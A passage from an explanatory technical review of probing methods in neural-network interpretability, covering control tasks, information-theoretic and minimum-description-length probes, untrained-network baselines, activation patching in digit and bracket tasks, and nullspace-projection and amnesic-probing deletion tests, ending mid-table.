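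Another shortcut is memorisation. Hewitt and Liang measure it with control tasks, which give each word one fixed random label. For part-of-speech tagging, they drew each word's label from 45 tags, using the tag frequencies in the real data. In these tasks, a probe can't be expected to beat chance on words missing from the training set.

Their second task was to find which other word in the sentence each word depends on grammatically. The answers are positions in the sentence, so the control can't use random tags. It instead gives each word one of three fixed rules: point to itself, to the first word or to the last word.

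The probes took as input the first layer of ELMo, an older language model built from recurrent networks. On the dependency task, a nonlinear probe scored 92.3% on the real labels and 93.0% on the control, so its selectivity (the first score minus the second) was −0.7 points. A simpler bilinear probe scored 89.0% and 82.4%, a selectivity of 6.6 points. For tagging, shrinking the nonlinear probe's hidden layer from 1,000 units to 10 raised its selectivity from 4.5 to 16.6 points and lowered its accuracy by only 0.1 points. Dropout, the most popular way to constrain such probes, didn't reliably improve selectivity.

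Ranking layers by selectivity instead of accuracy can also reverse their order. The linear tagging probe was slightly more accurate on ELMo's first layer than on its second (97.2% against 96.6%), but less selective (26.0 points against 31.4). Hewitt and Liang suggest that words are easier to identify from the first layer, which would give the probe on that layer an advantage unrelated to grammar.

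A weakness of this method is that control accuracy depends on the network as well as the probe, because a probe can memorise a word's label only if the activations reveal the word. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) ran into this problem when it prompted the language model itself for the label and scored 74.48% on a control task. Its selectivity would have been the lowest of any probe in the study, although the paper's other experiments pointed to the opposite conclusion.

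The control must also match the shortcut a probe could take. In the ring puzzle, every probe reads the same space token, so there is no word to memorise. For probes that read many positions, *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* gives all states at one position the same random label. The control then measures how well a probe can do by recognising the position.

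### Information, effort and readability

Pimentel, Valvoda and colleagues (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure*, reject the preference for restrained probes. They define the aim of probing as estimating the mutual information between a property T and a representation R:

I(T; R) = H(T) − H(T | R)

H(T) is the uncertainty about the property T, and H(T | R) is the uncertainty that remains once the representation R is known. No probe can have an expected loss below H(T | R), so H(T) minus the expected loss is a lower bound on the information R contains about T. A probe with a lower expected loss gives a tighter bound, however complex the probe is. A probe at chance gives a bound of zero, which is compatible with any amount of information.

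They also prove that the activations of BERT, a transformer language model, contain exactly as much information about a word's part of speech as the sentence does, assuming only that no two sentences produce the same activations. A perfect probe would therefore reveal something about language but nothing about BERT. Much the same holds for small transformers, because two prompts usually produce at least slightly different vectors at any position that can attend to the tokens where they differ. Strictly speaking, then, the information is nearly always present, even when a probe gives a null result.

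In practice, even powerful probes fall short of this ideal. Pimentel and colleagues compared BERT with fastText, which gives each word one fixed vector regardless of context. BERT seemed to carry more information about part of speech in only five of 11 languages. In Turkish it seemed to carry 0.13 bits less. That is impossible under their assumption, so the apparent deficit must come from imperfect probes.

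Pimentel and colleagues concede that researchers may care more about how easily a probe can extract information, and they call for a rigorous measure of that ease. Two papers from the same year propose such measures.

Voita and Titov (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length*, measure how many bits it takes to send the labels to someone who already has the activations. The total has to cover the cost of the probe as well as its errors. In their online version, the sender transmits the first t₁ labels without a probe. Both sides then fit the same probe to those labels, use it to compress the next block, refit it, and so on. With K classes, the total length is

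L = t₁ log₂ K − Σᵢ log₂ pᵢ(next block of labels | activations)

where pᵢ is the probability given by the probe after i blocks. Suppose that there are 1,000 balanced yes-or-no labels, and that a probe is useless until it has seen 100 of them, then gives every correct label a probability of 0.99. The message takes about 113 bits. If the probe needs 800 labels to get there, the message takes about 803 bits, although both probes end up equally accurate.

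This measure can rank two tasks in the opposite order from accuracy. On ELMo's embedding layer, a probe with two hidden layers scored 93.7% on real tags and 96.3% on a control task, but the real tags took 173 kilobits to send and the control tags took 302. Voita and Titov also used a version that counts the probe's weights directly in the total and prunes unneeded units. It kept 33 and 49 units in the two hidden layers for the real tags, and 214 and 137 for the control tags.

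Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2020), in *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints*, instead fix the family V of predictors that someone is allowed to use. The usable information from X to Y is

I_V(X → Y) = H_V(Y) − H_V(Y | X)

Here H_V(Y | X) is the lowest expected log loss that any predictor in V can achieve with X, and H_V(Y) is the lowest without it. If V contains every possible predictor, the difference H_V(Y) − H_V(Y | X) is ordinary mutual information. If V contains only linear predictors with Gaussian errors of fixed variance, the difference is R² multiplied by the variance of Y.

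Computation can create usable information, although it can't create mutual information. Xu and colleagues give the example of an encrypted message, which is far more useful to a reader once decrypted, though it contains the same information. Similarly, the activations contain no information about the exclusive or that linear probes can use before the MLP, and one bit afterwards. The theorem about equal class means also fits this definition, since the means are equal exactly when linear classifiers have zero usable information. *Bridging Functional and Representational Similarity via Usable Information* (2026) describes an extension that measures what a representation adds beyond another variable, such as position.

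### Simple or powerful probes

Hewitt and Liang disagree with Pimentel and colleagues about what the same errors show. The nonlinear tagging probe often mistook singular names ending in "s", such as "Environmental Systems Co.", for plurals. Hewitt and Liang suspect that it combined separate cues for names and plurals, and so gave a less faithful picture of ELMo. Pimentel and colleagues reply that the linear probe makes more errors overall, so the nonlinear probe is less likely to mislead. They also ask why researchers should penalise memorisation, which is a large part of knowing a language, and point out that the best possible solution to a control task is a lookup table with no learned weights.

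Pimentel and colleagues are right that a weak probe can't establish that information is missing. But a powerful enough probe can do the computation itself, so its success would be little evidence of what the network has computed.

A sensible compromise is to match the probe to what the next component can do. A linear probe suits a variable that an attention head is supposed to read, because heads read the residual stream linearly. If an MLP is supposed to read the variable, a probe with one small hidden layer is a better match, since MLPs can use squares and thresholds. Such a probe needs only two hidden units to read the puzzle's country variable.

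### Six findings removed by a control

*Steerable but Not Decodable* (Nadaf, 2026) shows why a nonlinear probe's score is hard to interpret without a control. It studies function vectors, which are differences between a model's average activations on prompts with and without worked examples of a task. Adding such a vector to the residual stream can make the model perform the task without examples. Nadaf tested 12 tasks on six language models with 7 to 9 billion parameters. In 10 of the 72 task-model combinations, adding the vector made the model perform the task, although the logit lens did not find the answer at any layer when the model ran without the vector.

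Nadaf then trained nonlinear probes to name the answer from that ordinary run, and counted a probe as correct if the answer was among its top ten guesses. Nadaf also trained control probes on shuffled answers. For the task of naming an object's colour, the real probes scored between 0.82 and 0.88 in the six models, while the controls scored between 0.88 and 0.99. There are so few common colours that ten guesses cover most of them, whatever the object. The six apparent successes were therefore null results, but they didn't show that the models lacked the information, because the test was too easy to show whether they had it.

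The nonlinear probes recovered five of the ten combinations that the logit lens had missed. The clearest case was naming a word's first letter in one version of Gemma, where the lens scored 0.081, the probe 0.912 and the control 0.346. No decoder tried could recover the other five, which were object colour in three models, first letter in one and synonyms in one.

Nadaf takes these five tasks as the strongest evidence that steering can work where nothing is decodable, but they seem to be weaker evidence than that. Each task had at most 95 distinct inputs, and the probes had to work on unseen inputs using activations with thousands of dimensions. Many of the synonyms in the test set may never have appeared as answers in training, in which case a probe had little chance of predicting them. Steering also had an easier test, because most tasks counted it as a success if the answer appeared anywhere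 in the first few words generated. Finally, the probes read the model without the steering vector, and the vector may have caused the model to compute an answer it would not otherwise have computed.

### The order in which to check a null result

The cheapest checks come first, along with those that could make the later ones unnecessary.

1. Check whether the information can reach the probed position. If the causal mask hides the relevant tokens, no probe can succeed and the result says nothing about training.
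2. Run the same probe on a variable that is certainly readable there, such as the current token. Then add a weak artificial signal to the activations and see how strong it must be before the probe finds it. If the probe misses a strong signal, the fault lies in the fitting.
3. Recalculate chance level from the class frequencies, and report AUROC or loss alongside accuracy. Look for prompts shared between the training and test sets, especially if the score is below chance.
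4. Give a confidence interval for the score. Plot the score against the number of training examples and try weaker penalties.
5. Compare the class means, and fit separate probes for each value of other known variables. This revealed the ownership code in Othello without any nonlinear probe.
6. Add squares and products of the main directions, then try a small hidden layer. Give each probe a control that matches its likely shortcut, and compare it with the same probe on an untrained model.
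7. Probe other layers and positions, and join the outputs of several heads, since a variable may be split across them.
8. Patch the activations between runs that differ in the variable. If the output follows, the patched activations carry something that depends on the variable, even if no probe has found how the network encodes it.

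## Extracting digits in another base: what an untrained network already shows

A probe can also score far above chance on an untrained network. In *Represented Is Not Computed*, Ishita Darade and Sushrut Thorat fitted the same probes to small transformers before and after training, and tested whether the trained models used what the probes could read.

The prompt gives a number N, a base B and a digit position D, which counts from the right and starts at zero. The model has to output that digit of N written in base B:

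y = ⌊N / B^D⌋ mod B

For example, 500 in base 7 is 1313, because 500 = 343 + 3·49 + 7 + 3. For D = 2, the formula gives the following:

| Step | Value |
|---|---|
| B^D | 49 |
| N / B^D | 10.2 |
| Round down | 10 |
| Remainder after dividing by 7 | 3 |

Bases run from 2 to 30, so the model writes every answer as two decimal characters, in this case 03. Some prompts ask for the position just beyond the number's leading digit, where the answer is 00.

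Darade and Thorat trained three ten-layer transformers with a 384-dimensional residual stream on numbers up to 999. The models had seen each test number and each test base in training, but never together. They answered 99.83% of the test questions correctly.

### Probe scores and two baselines

The formula suggests an algorithm that computes the power, then the quotient, then the answer. In the test prompts, N and B come before D, so the position of D can attend to everything the quotient depends on. The table shows the best linear probe for each variable. Darade and Thorat number the layers from 0 to 9.

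| Variable | Best place to read it | R², trained network | R², regression on N, B and D |
|---|---|---|---|
| B^D | position of D, layer 0 | 1.00 | 0.25 |
| N / B^D, exact or rounded down | position of D, layer 2 | 0.96 | 0.50 |
| Answer | first answer character, layer 9 | 0.94 | 0.33 |

The variables become most readable in the order the formula suggests. The last column shows an input-only baseline, a linear regression on the three raw numbers, which the probes clearly beat.

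This baseline is weak for the quotient, though, because a linear regression can't make the effect of N depend on D. When D is 0, the quotient is N and can be as large as 999. For higher D it is usually much smaller, so most of its variance comes from the prompts with D = 0. A rule that predicts N when D is 0 and one constant otherwise has an R² of about 0.97 over the task's full range of numbers and bases, although the exact figure depends on which bases a run holds out. The probes' 0.96 is therefore no evidence that the network divides. Separate scores for each D, or a probe for the logarithm of the quotient, would be more informative.

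Darade and Thorat also rebuilt each network with its initial random weights and repeated the probing. They express the effect of training as the share of the remaining gap that it closed:

(R² trained − R² untrained) / (1 − R² untrained)

This share peaked at 98% for B^D (layer 0), 33% for the quotient (layer 6) and 89% for the answer (layer 9).

The 33% means that the quotient was nearly as readable before training as after. At layer 2, the trained score was 0.96, and training closed at most a third of the gap between the untrained score and a perfect score of 1. If the three runs behaved alike, the untrained networks must have scored about 0.94 or more. At one of the places compared, the untrained networks scored 0.08 higher on average than the trained ones.

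The 98% for B^D is harder to interpret, because measuring the share of the gap closed magnifies small differences near the ceiling. Going from 0.75 to 0.995 closes 98% of the gap to 1, but so does going from 0.95 to 0.999.

The gain for the answer seems to be partly an artefact. The 89% implies that the untrained networks scored about 0.45. The probe reads the position of the first answer character, which the trained model has just generated and almost always gets right. In base 30, if all digits from 0 to 29 are equally common, that character alone predicts the answer with an R² of 0.89. If Darade and Thorat repeated the procedure exactly, an untrained network would generate an arbitrary character instead. A fairer baseline would give the untrained network the correct first character.

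### Why random layers are readable

With random weights, no query matches any key particularly well, so each attention head spreads its attention fairly evenly over the earlier positions. After one layer, the position of D holds a mixture of the tokens for N, B and D, even though the network hasn't been trained to combine them.

From a plain mixture of two tokens, a linear probe can read a function of the first token plus a function of the second, but not their exclusive or. The MLP can help because its hidden units compute hundreds of arbitrary nonlinear functions of the mixture, and fitting the probe finds the weighted sum of them that comes closest to the variable.

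Cagnetta and Acevedo give a counting version of this argument. Their model reads sentences generated from a binary tree, and its residual stream has 768 dimensions. The grammar allows 32 different first tokens and 256 different first pairs, so a probe has 768 weights to satisfy at most 256 equations, one for each possible beginning of the sentence. They conclude that any map that gives each beginning its own vector, "including a randomly initialised layer", makes every function of the beginning linearly readable.

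The equations for a linear probe have a solution for every variable only if the vectors are linearly independent. A random nonlinear layer normally makes them independent when there are fewer vectors than dimensions, but not every map does. Training can arrange the vectors in a plane, as with the six permutation states on a hexagon. A linear probe can't read the parity of those states, even though their vectors are all different, because the vectors lie in one plane.

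At later positions, there are far more than 768 possible beginnings, so the guarantee no longer holds. Cagnetta and Acevedo point out that a random layer still computes many features of the text so far, from which the probe can recover part of any variable.

How much a linear probe recovers from an untrained network depends on the network's width and the variable's smoothness. In *Is a Linear Probe Evidence of a Linear Representation?*, Kutluozen, Internò and Klindt (2026) state a result from the theory of random features. If a variable belongs to the class of functions that the random features can represent in the limit, a wide enough random layer makes it linearly readable to any chosen accuracy, with high probability. In a simulation, they passed two hidden numbers through 256 fixed random cosine waves and then an untrained two-layer network. Once the network was about 100 units wide,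 a linear probe recovered both numbers with an R² of nearly 1, as well as it did from a trained network.

In the digit task, the counting argument nearly applies to B^D. Each run's probe data contained only ten bases, which allow about 46 combinations of base and digit position, far fewer than the 384 dimensions. The cross-validation shuffled individual prompts, so nearly every combination in a test fold also occurred in the training folds. A probe could have memorised the value of B^D for each combination, much as probes could recognise repeated rings when Sesodia and colleagues split their data by question. Holding out whole bases would test whether the probe had found a direction that tracks B^D in general.

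The counting argument doesn't cover the quotient, because the quotient also depends on N, and the probe data contained roughly 4,000 different prompts. But a random layer only has to supply a rough version of "N when D is 0" for a probe to score well.

The untrained baseline also depends on the probe. Kutluozen and colleagues probed DINOv3, an image network, for the positions of people and animals in drawn scenes. With a fixed ridge penalty, R² was 0.88 for the trained network and 0.33 for an untrained one. Choosing the penalty by cross-validation raised the untrained score to 0.66, because the fixed penalty had suppressed the untrained network's low-variance directions. Using a penalty that suits only the trained network would exaggerate the effect of training. Darade and Thorat used ordinary regression without a penalty, which avoids this problem.

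The reverse regression, from the variables to the activations, showed a clearer difference between the two image networks. The positions explained 18% of the trained network's activation variance and 2% of the untrained network's. But on two of three standard image benchmarks, the variables explained a larger share of the variance in the untrained network, whose activations varied along only a few directions.

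### What a high or low untrained score shows

If a probe scores as well on an untrained network as on a trained one, the architecture, input format and data are enough to explain its success, so the score is no evidence that training created the representation. In *Interpreting GFlowNets for Drug Discovery*, A S, Ranasinghe and Tam (2025) probed for chemical properties, such as size and polarity, in a network that builds drug molecules step by step. Probes on a randomly initialised network of the same design did essentially as well on every property, and came within 0.005 on drug-likeness.

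A S and colleagues conclude that the readable properties reflect the architecture and the input features "rather than anything the model learned". This goes slightly too far, because training may have replaced a random code with a learned one that is equally readable, or later layers may have learned to use what random layers would have provided anyway. Equal scores for the trained and untrained networks are consistent with both possibilities, as well as with a trained network that ignores the property.

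When a probe on an untrained network scores at chance, the result supports a stronger conclusion, because neither the input nor random mixing can explain the trained network's score. *Transformers Can Implement Preconditioned Richardson Iteration for In-Context Gaussian Kernel Regression* (2026) gives an example. The model receives examples of an unknown function and must predict its value at a new point. Probes on the trained network predicted this value more accurately in later layers. When the researchers retrained the probes on a random network with 40 examples in the prompt, their error stayed close to the first-layer error. A random layer computes fixed features of the prompt, which help little when the function changes with every prompt.

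Even so, a chance-level baseline needs checking. The untrained looped model in the ring puzzle may have scored at chance only because its initial weights wrote nothing to the residual stream.

Many cases fall in between. *Studying the Effects of Task Diversity Using Small Mathematical Worlds* (2026), which trains small models on permutation tasks, reports an average R² of 0.215 over 32 variables for probes on untrained transformers. Models trained on 8 or 16 tasks had a higher average, and only the increase over 0.215 can count as an effect of training.

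Shuffled-label controls can't replace this comparison, because they score about chance on trained and untrained networks alike. They can also be easy to beat. *PhysSAE* (2026) studies networks that solve differential equations, and every variable it tested easily passed such a control. Those variables change smoothly over space and time, and shuffling their values over the grid points destroys that smoothness. The paper therefore compares each network with five untrained ones and with networks trained on other equations, and requires it to beat the 95th percentile of that group. Including networks trained on other equations makes the test stricter, since a variable they encode equally well is little evidence of what training on this particular equation does.

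### Testing against many random networks

A single untrained network is a small sample because its score depends on its random weights. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) proposes a formal test. The title refers to a 2009 experiment in which researchers put a dead salmon in a brain scanner and showed it photographs of people in social situations. The usual analysis showed apparent responses in parts of the fish's brain because it didn't correct for the number of regions tested.

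The researchers produced a similar artefact with a randomly initialised BERT. They ran 300 sentences from film reviews through it, averaged each sentence's activations, and tested whether any layer's main directions correlated with the reviewer's opinion. Several correlations were nominally significant, and a simple probe also achieved better-than-trivial accuracy. The researchers deliberately did not correct for multiple tests, and they expect these weak correlations to disappear after correction.

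Their test works like a permutation test, with the same p-value formula, but it randomises the network instead of the labels and refits the probe on each random network. With 20 random networks, the smallest possible p-value is 0.048. In the appendix, they apply the test to three probing tasks, with 100 random networks for each.

In a test on 1,000 sentences from film reviews, probes on every layer of the pretrained BERT identified the reviewer's opinion far better than random guessing. BERT's advantage over the random networks tended to grow in later layers, but it was not statistically significant at any layer. This is probably because an average of random word vectors still records which words occur, and words such as "awful" reveal the reviewer's opinion. BERT may have learned something about opinions, but these probe scores can't show that it did.

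For part of speech, only probes on the middle layers outperform probes on the random networks. Much of the information in the other layers is already available from the word itself, and random layers preserve it.

The third task was to predict the latitude and longitude of places from their names, using Pythia-160M. This time the baseline kept the trained embedding table and randomised only the layers above it, so the comparison measures what the trained layers add to the embeddings, as with the models trained on routes through cities. R² was about 0.45 at the embeddings and fell to about 0.38 after the last random layer. The trained layers did slightly better than the random ones, and by the end of the network the difference was about 25 standard deviations.

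The gap of 25 standard deviations sounds larger than it is, because it is measured against the spread of scores among random networks. If those scores had a standard deviation of 0.004, for instance, the gap would be an R² difference of only 0.1. Researchers should report the raw difference alongside the test result.

### What the output reads from the position of D

These baselines don't show whether the network uses a variable. In the digit task, the output positions could read the quotient from D's position, or they could read only D there and get N and B from their own tokens. Darade and Thorat tested this in two ways.

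First, they blocked the two output positions from attending to the position of D in chosen layers:

| Layers blocked | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| None | 99.83% |
| 4 to 9 | 99.75% |
| 2 to 9 | 91.04% |
| 1 to 9 | 35.06% |
| All | 32.06% |

Most of the information the output uses from this position therefore passes through layer 1, which reads the stream after layer 0. The quotient is most readable after layer 2, and only layers 3 to 9 can read that state. Blocking layers 2 to 9 while leaving the earlier layers open lowered accuracy by less than nine percentage points. The final 32% is roughly what a model could achieve by using N and B and guessing D, since most pairs allow only three or four questions.

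Blocking shows when the output reads from this position, but not what it reads. To find out, Darade and Thorat used a form of activation patching. They took a question the model had answered correctly and a second prompt, the donor, with a different answer. In every layer, they replaced the keys and values that the output positions read from D's position with those from the donor, and changed nothing else.

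The model gave the donor's answer in 99.84% of cases when the donor differed only in D, and always kept its original answer when the donor differed only in N or only in B. If the output had relied on the quotient stored at this position, a different N or B should have changed the answer. The output therefore uses only D from this position, even though the quotient is also readable there.

Darade and Thorat searched for the attention connections that the models need, and the results support this picture. When they kept only 28% of the possible connections between pairs of positions, the models still answered 93.40% of the test questions correctly. In the remaining connections, N, B and D reach the output mostly by separate routes and combine only there.

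Darade and Thorat describe their claim as "deliberately narrower" than saying that the model never carries out the formula. They rule out that the output reads the quotient from the position of D as an intermediate result. They call a variable "computed" if the model uses it to form its answer. They didn't analyze the computation at the output positions, which may well involve a power and a quotient.

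Training makes the quotient more readable even where the output doesn't use it. Darade and Thorat suggest that this could be a side effect of shared weights. Every position passes through the same MLPs, so a transformation that the output positions need may also act on the position of D. Rofin and colleagues found evidence of such an effect in Othello, where training on other predictions helped make squares that didn't matter for the next move readable. Nesting depth in bracket sequences also seems to be readable without being used.

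Even a probe that beats every baseline doesn't show whether the model uses the variable. *Linear Pin Representations and the Limits of Patching Evidence*, a 2026 study of a 270-million-parameter chess transformer that evaluates moves without searching ahead, combined all three controls. The variable was whether a piece is pinned, meaning that it can't move without exposing its own king to capture. A linear probe scored well above the same probe on the raw board, on an untrained model and on random labels, which is good evidence that training made pins more readable.

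The interventions gave a less clear result. Moving the activations along the pin direction changed the model's estimates of how good each move was, as expected if the model uses pins. But at the same strength, a placebo direction had a larger effect, although it was almost at right angles to the pin direction. The placebo was the direction for the broader concept of a king standing in line with an enemy rook, bishop or queen. The model's recommended move rarely changed.

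## Bracket matching: readable variables, deleted directions and use

Balanced bracket strings are a good test of whether a network uses what a probe can read, because simple rules determine every hidden variable. In *Dissociating Decodability and Causal Use in Bracket-Sequence Transformers*, Sharma, Dawes and Raval trained two-layer transformers with one head per layer to predict the next token in these strings. Their base models handled 20 bracket types, nested up to ten deep, with a residual stream of 16, 32 or 64 dimensions. Four harder variants had 20 to 40 bracket types and up to 18 levels of nesting.

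Depth is the number of brackets still open at a given point, and the current open bracket is the one among them that opened last. For the string ([{}]), they are as follows:

| After token | ( | [ | { | } | ] | ) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Depth | 1 | 2 | 3 | 2 | 1 | 0 |
| Current open bracket | ( | [ | { | [ | ( | none |

The third variable, distance, counts the steps between two tokens in the tree that the nesting defines. The outermost brackets of this string are two steps apart, presumably one step up from "(" to the pair's node and one down to ")".

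The model only needs to know the current open bracket to close it correctly. Depth changes which tokens can come next only at zero, where the string can end but no bracket can close, and at the maximum, where the next token must close a bracket. The study's main score, long-distance accuracy, hardly depends on either case. It is the share of closing brackets that the model gets right when the matching bracket is at least ten positions back. The base models scored between 98.2% and 100%.

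### Readable variables and one attention connection

Sharma and colleagues fitted their probes to the stream after the second layer. In the 64-dimensional base model, a linear probe identified the current open bracket every time. The depth probe's predictions correlated with the true depth at 0.67 and had an R² of 0.44. In the harder variants, the R² for depth was between 0.71 and 0.89. For distance, the correlation was 0.35 and R² was −0.17, which is worse than always predicting the mean. Distance is therefore only weakly readable, in that larger predictions tend to go with larger distances.

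Depth may be partly readable even in an untrained model. It equals the number of opening brackets so far minus the number of closing ones, so a head that spreads its attention evenly over the earlier tokens collects most of the information needed to read it. The study reports no untrained-model baseline, which would show how much training adds.

The attention pattern is much sharper than the depth code. At positions where the model has to predict a closing bracket, the second-layer head puts 0.98 to 0.997 of its attention on the matching opening bracket, compared with 0.013 if it attended to all positions equally. The first-layer head spreads its attention widely.

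When the researchers masked that single connection in the harder variants, long-distance accuracy fell by 0.967 on average. Accuracy was then about 4.6% with 20 bracket types, 3.3% with 30 and 2.5% with 40. Picking a type at random would give 5%, 3.3% and 2.5%, so the masked models seem to have had no information about which bracket to close. Masking a random connection lowered accuracy by only 0.014, but this is a weak control because the other connections carry almost no attention.

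Activation patching locates the retrieval in the same head. The researchers changed the type of one opening bracket so that the model predicted the wrong closing bracket, then restored activations from the original run at the position where the model makes its prediction. Restoring the residual stream there before the second-layer attention recovered nothing, while restoring it afterwards recovered the correct answer completely. As the researchers point out, the architecture guarantees the complete recovery because no information moves between positions after that step. The failed recovery is more informative because it shows that the first layer had not brought the bracket's type to this position in a form the model could use.

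Other trained models may not work this way. One additional training run reached similar accuracy with the retrieval in the first layer. Wen, Li and colleagues (2023) found in *Transformers are uninterpretable with myopic methods* that two-layer transformers with at least 97% accuracy on bracket strings often don't attend to the matching bracket at all.

Sharma and colleagues also trained the same architecture to match a verb to its subject in template sentences with up to three distracting nouns. In three of four runs, masking the second-layer connection from verb to subject reduced accuracy to chance. In the fourth, the first layer also carried some of the information, and accuracy collapsed only after masking the connection in both layers.

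### Deleting the probe's directions

Next, the researchers deleted the directions that the depth and distance probes had found. Deleting depth had no effect on accuracy in the harder variants. For distance, they deleted subspaces of increasing size from the 64-dimensional stream and compared the loss of accuracy with that from random subspaces:

| Dimensions deleted | Loss, distance probe's subspace | Loss, random subspace |
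|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.000 | 0.197 |
| 4 | 0.006 | 0.301 |
| 8 | 0.015 | 0.485 |
| 16 | 0.316 | 0.625 |

Sharma and colleagues conclude that the model encodes depth and distance but doesn't need these directions of the stream for its predictions. This contrasts sharply with the result of masking the connection, but the two interventions act at different points in the computation. Sharma and colleagues deleted the directions after the second layer, where the probes read the stream. Only the output layer comes after that, so the deletions couldn't affect attention. At most, they show that the output layer doesn't need depth, much as the output in the digit task uses only D from a position where the quotient is also readable.

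Depth could still help the second-layer head find the right bracket. The current open bracket is always the latest opening bracket whose depth equals the current depth. In the example string, the depth after "}" is 2, and the latest opening bracket to reach depth 2 is "[". A model could compute depth in the first layer and match depths in the second. The second-layer head would then copy the bracket's type but not the depth that guided its attention.

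The researchers passed the probe's directions through the second layer's query and key matrices and removed the resulting components from the queries and keys. Removing 8, 16 and 32 dimensions reduced attention to the current open bracket by 0.78, 0.82 and 0.89. They infer that the model uses these directions to compute the attention, which is plausible. However, they report no random control for this test, and deleting eight random dimensions from the residual stream was already very damaging.

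A small loss of accuracy after a deletion can be misleading. The researchers also deleted the probe's direction for the current open bracket, and accuracy fell far less than after masking. They take this as a sign that the model uses this variable in the attention pattern rather than in the residual stream. But the residual stream is the output layer's only input, so the output layer has to get the type of bracket from there. With 20 types, the code for the current open bracket can span 19 directions, and deleting one leaves most of the code intact.

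### Refitting the probe after a deletion

In *Refit the Probe*, Yuhang Jiang proposes checking for this problem by deleting the probe's direction and then fitting a new probe to what remains. Jiang trained four-layer models with a 128-dimensional stream to output a running value at every position. The value was the parity of the bits so far, the product of a sequence of permutations of three objects, or the depth of nesting in a bracket string. The study covers transformers and several recurrent networks, including Mamba, a recent alternative to transformers.

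The new probes recovered almost all of the original accuracy. For depth after the transformer's first layer, accuracy was 1.000 before and after the deletion. For parity after Mamba's last layer, it was 0.987 before and 0.988 after. Across all tasks and architectures, 58 of 60 trained models stayed within 0.02 of their original score.

The effect on the models' own answers varied much more. Deleting one direction reduced the depth transformer's task accuracy by nearly a third, while the losses were between 0% and 4.9% on parity and permutations. Since the variable remained fully readable in both cases, Jiang argues that neither a large loss nor a loss of zero shows whether the model needed the variable.

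A two-dimensional example shows how both outcomes can arise. Suppose the stream stores a yes-or-no variable y twice, as h = (y, y), and the probe reads only the first coordinate. Deleting that coordinate leaves (0, y). The original probe now fails, but a new one can read y perfectly from the second coordinate. The model also fails if its next layer reads y from the first coordinate, but if that layer reads y from the second, the model still depends on y and is unaffected by the deletion.

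The example works only if the probe ignores one of the copies. A probe with a penalty on squared weights would use both equally, and deleting its direction, (1, 1), would leave (0, 0). The theorem about equal class means in *LEACE* explains why the two deletions have different results. The means here differ along (1, 1), so deleting (1, 1) makes them equal, but deleting (1, 0) doesn't.

A refitted probe can also succeed when the network stores only one copy of the variable. Let h = (y + n, n), where y is the variable and n is noise. The best probe subtracts the second coordinate from the first, so its direction is (1, −1), but the class means differ along (1, 0). Deleting the probe's direction leaves y/2 + n in both coordinates, and a new probe can still read y if the noise is small. A successful refit therefore shows that the deletion missed part of the difference between the class means,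 not that the network stored the variable redundantly.

### Iterative nullspace projection and amnesic probing

If one deletion isn't enough, the researcher can keep going. Ravfogel, Elazar and colleagues (2020), in *Null It Out*, introduced a method called iterative nullspace projection:

1. Fit a linear classifier for the variable.
2. Project every activation onto the classifier's nullspace, the set of vectors to which its weights give a score of zero. This deletes all the directions the classifier used.
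3. Fit a new classifier to the projected activations and delete its directions as well.
4. Stop when a new classifier does no better than always choosing the most common class.

In the example h = (y, y), a classifier that reads one coordinate at a time would need two rounds to remove y. Ravfogel and colleagues ran 35 rounds to remove gender from word vectors. A linear classifier's accuracy dropped from 100% to 49.3%, but a small nonlinear network still recovered gender with 85.0% accuracy, because the method removes only what linear classifiers can read.

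In *Amnesic Probing*, Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues (2020) used this kind of erasure to test whether a model uses a property. They removed a grammatical property from the last layer of the language model BERT and measured how well the model could still predict words. To separate the loss of the property from general damage, they also deleted the same number of random directions. As a second control, they gave the model the property's true labels and retrained its output layer to see whether this restored performance.

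With the words visible in the input, BERT normally identified 94.1% of them. After the researchers removed broad part-of-speech classes (noun, verb and so on), it identified 61.9%, compared with 89.7% after the random deletion. Removing information about where phrases begin didn't lower its accuracy, although a linear probe could read that information with 85.1% accuracy. Across the six properties tested, probe accuracy had almost no correlation with the damage from deletion. Six properties are too few to rule out a moderate correlation, but the phrase result shows that deleting a highly readable property can be harmless.

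Elazar and colleagues also deleted properties from earlier layers and then probed later ones. When they deleted part of speech from one of the first seven layers, with the words visible, probes on later layers lost only 6 to 13 percentage points of accuracy. Later layers can evidently make a deleted property linearly readable again, perhaps from nonlinear traces of it, so the model may still need a variable even if deleting it from one layer does no harm.

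The main weakness of iterative nullspace projection is how much it deletes. Dobrzeniecka, Fokkens and Sommerauer (2025), in *Improving Causal Interventions in Amnesic Probing with Mean Projection or LEACE*, repeated three of the BERT experiments. For grammatical relations, the method used 779 projections, although BERT's stream has only 768 dimensions. For two of the three properties, random deletions of the same size did more damage than the targeted ones, so the test couldn't show that BERT used those two properties.

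Two methods based on class means were much more economical. For broad parts of speech, they needed 12 directions instead of 240:

| Method | BERT's word accuracy | After an equally large random deletion |
|---|---|---|
| No deletion | 94.1% | not applicable |
| Iterative nullspace projection | 73.0% | 90.2% |
| Mean projection | 86.9% | 94.1% |
| LEACE | 90.2% | 94.0% |

All three methods made part of speech nearly unreadable to a linear probe, but the loss ranged from 4 to 21 percentage points. The evidence still supports the claim that BERT uses part of speech, though the size of the loss depends heavily on the deletion method.

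The extra damage probably comes from deleting other features. *Probing Classifiers are Unreliable for Concept Removal and Detection* (2022) reports that a probe gives some weight to other features even in a setup designed to favour the target alone. Each further round can therefore delete something that merely correlates with the variable. The extra rounds may also be unnecessary. *Better Hit the Nail on the Head than Beat around the Bush* (2022) reports that a single projection based on class means blocked linear classifiers about as well as 35 rounds of gender removal and disturbed the word vectors less.

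### The reversed conclusion

Jiang applied iterative nullspace projection to the running models and compared it with random subspaces of equal size. The losses below are shares of the accuracy above chance, so a loss of 1 means that the model falls to chance. All of the results are for the four-layer transformers:

| Task | Directions deleted (of 128) | Accuracy of a new probe (chance) | Loss | Loss, random subspace |
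|---|---|---|---|---|
| Parity | 96 | 0.66 (0.50) | 0.95 | 0.00 |
| Permutations | 96 | 0.19 (0.17) | 0.97 | 0.04 |
| Bracket depth | 32 | not given | 0.83 | 0.04 |
| Bracket depth | 100 | 0.31 (0.09) | 0.93 | 0.59 |

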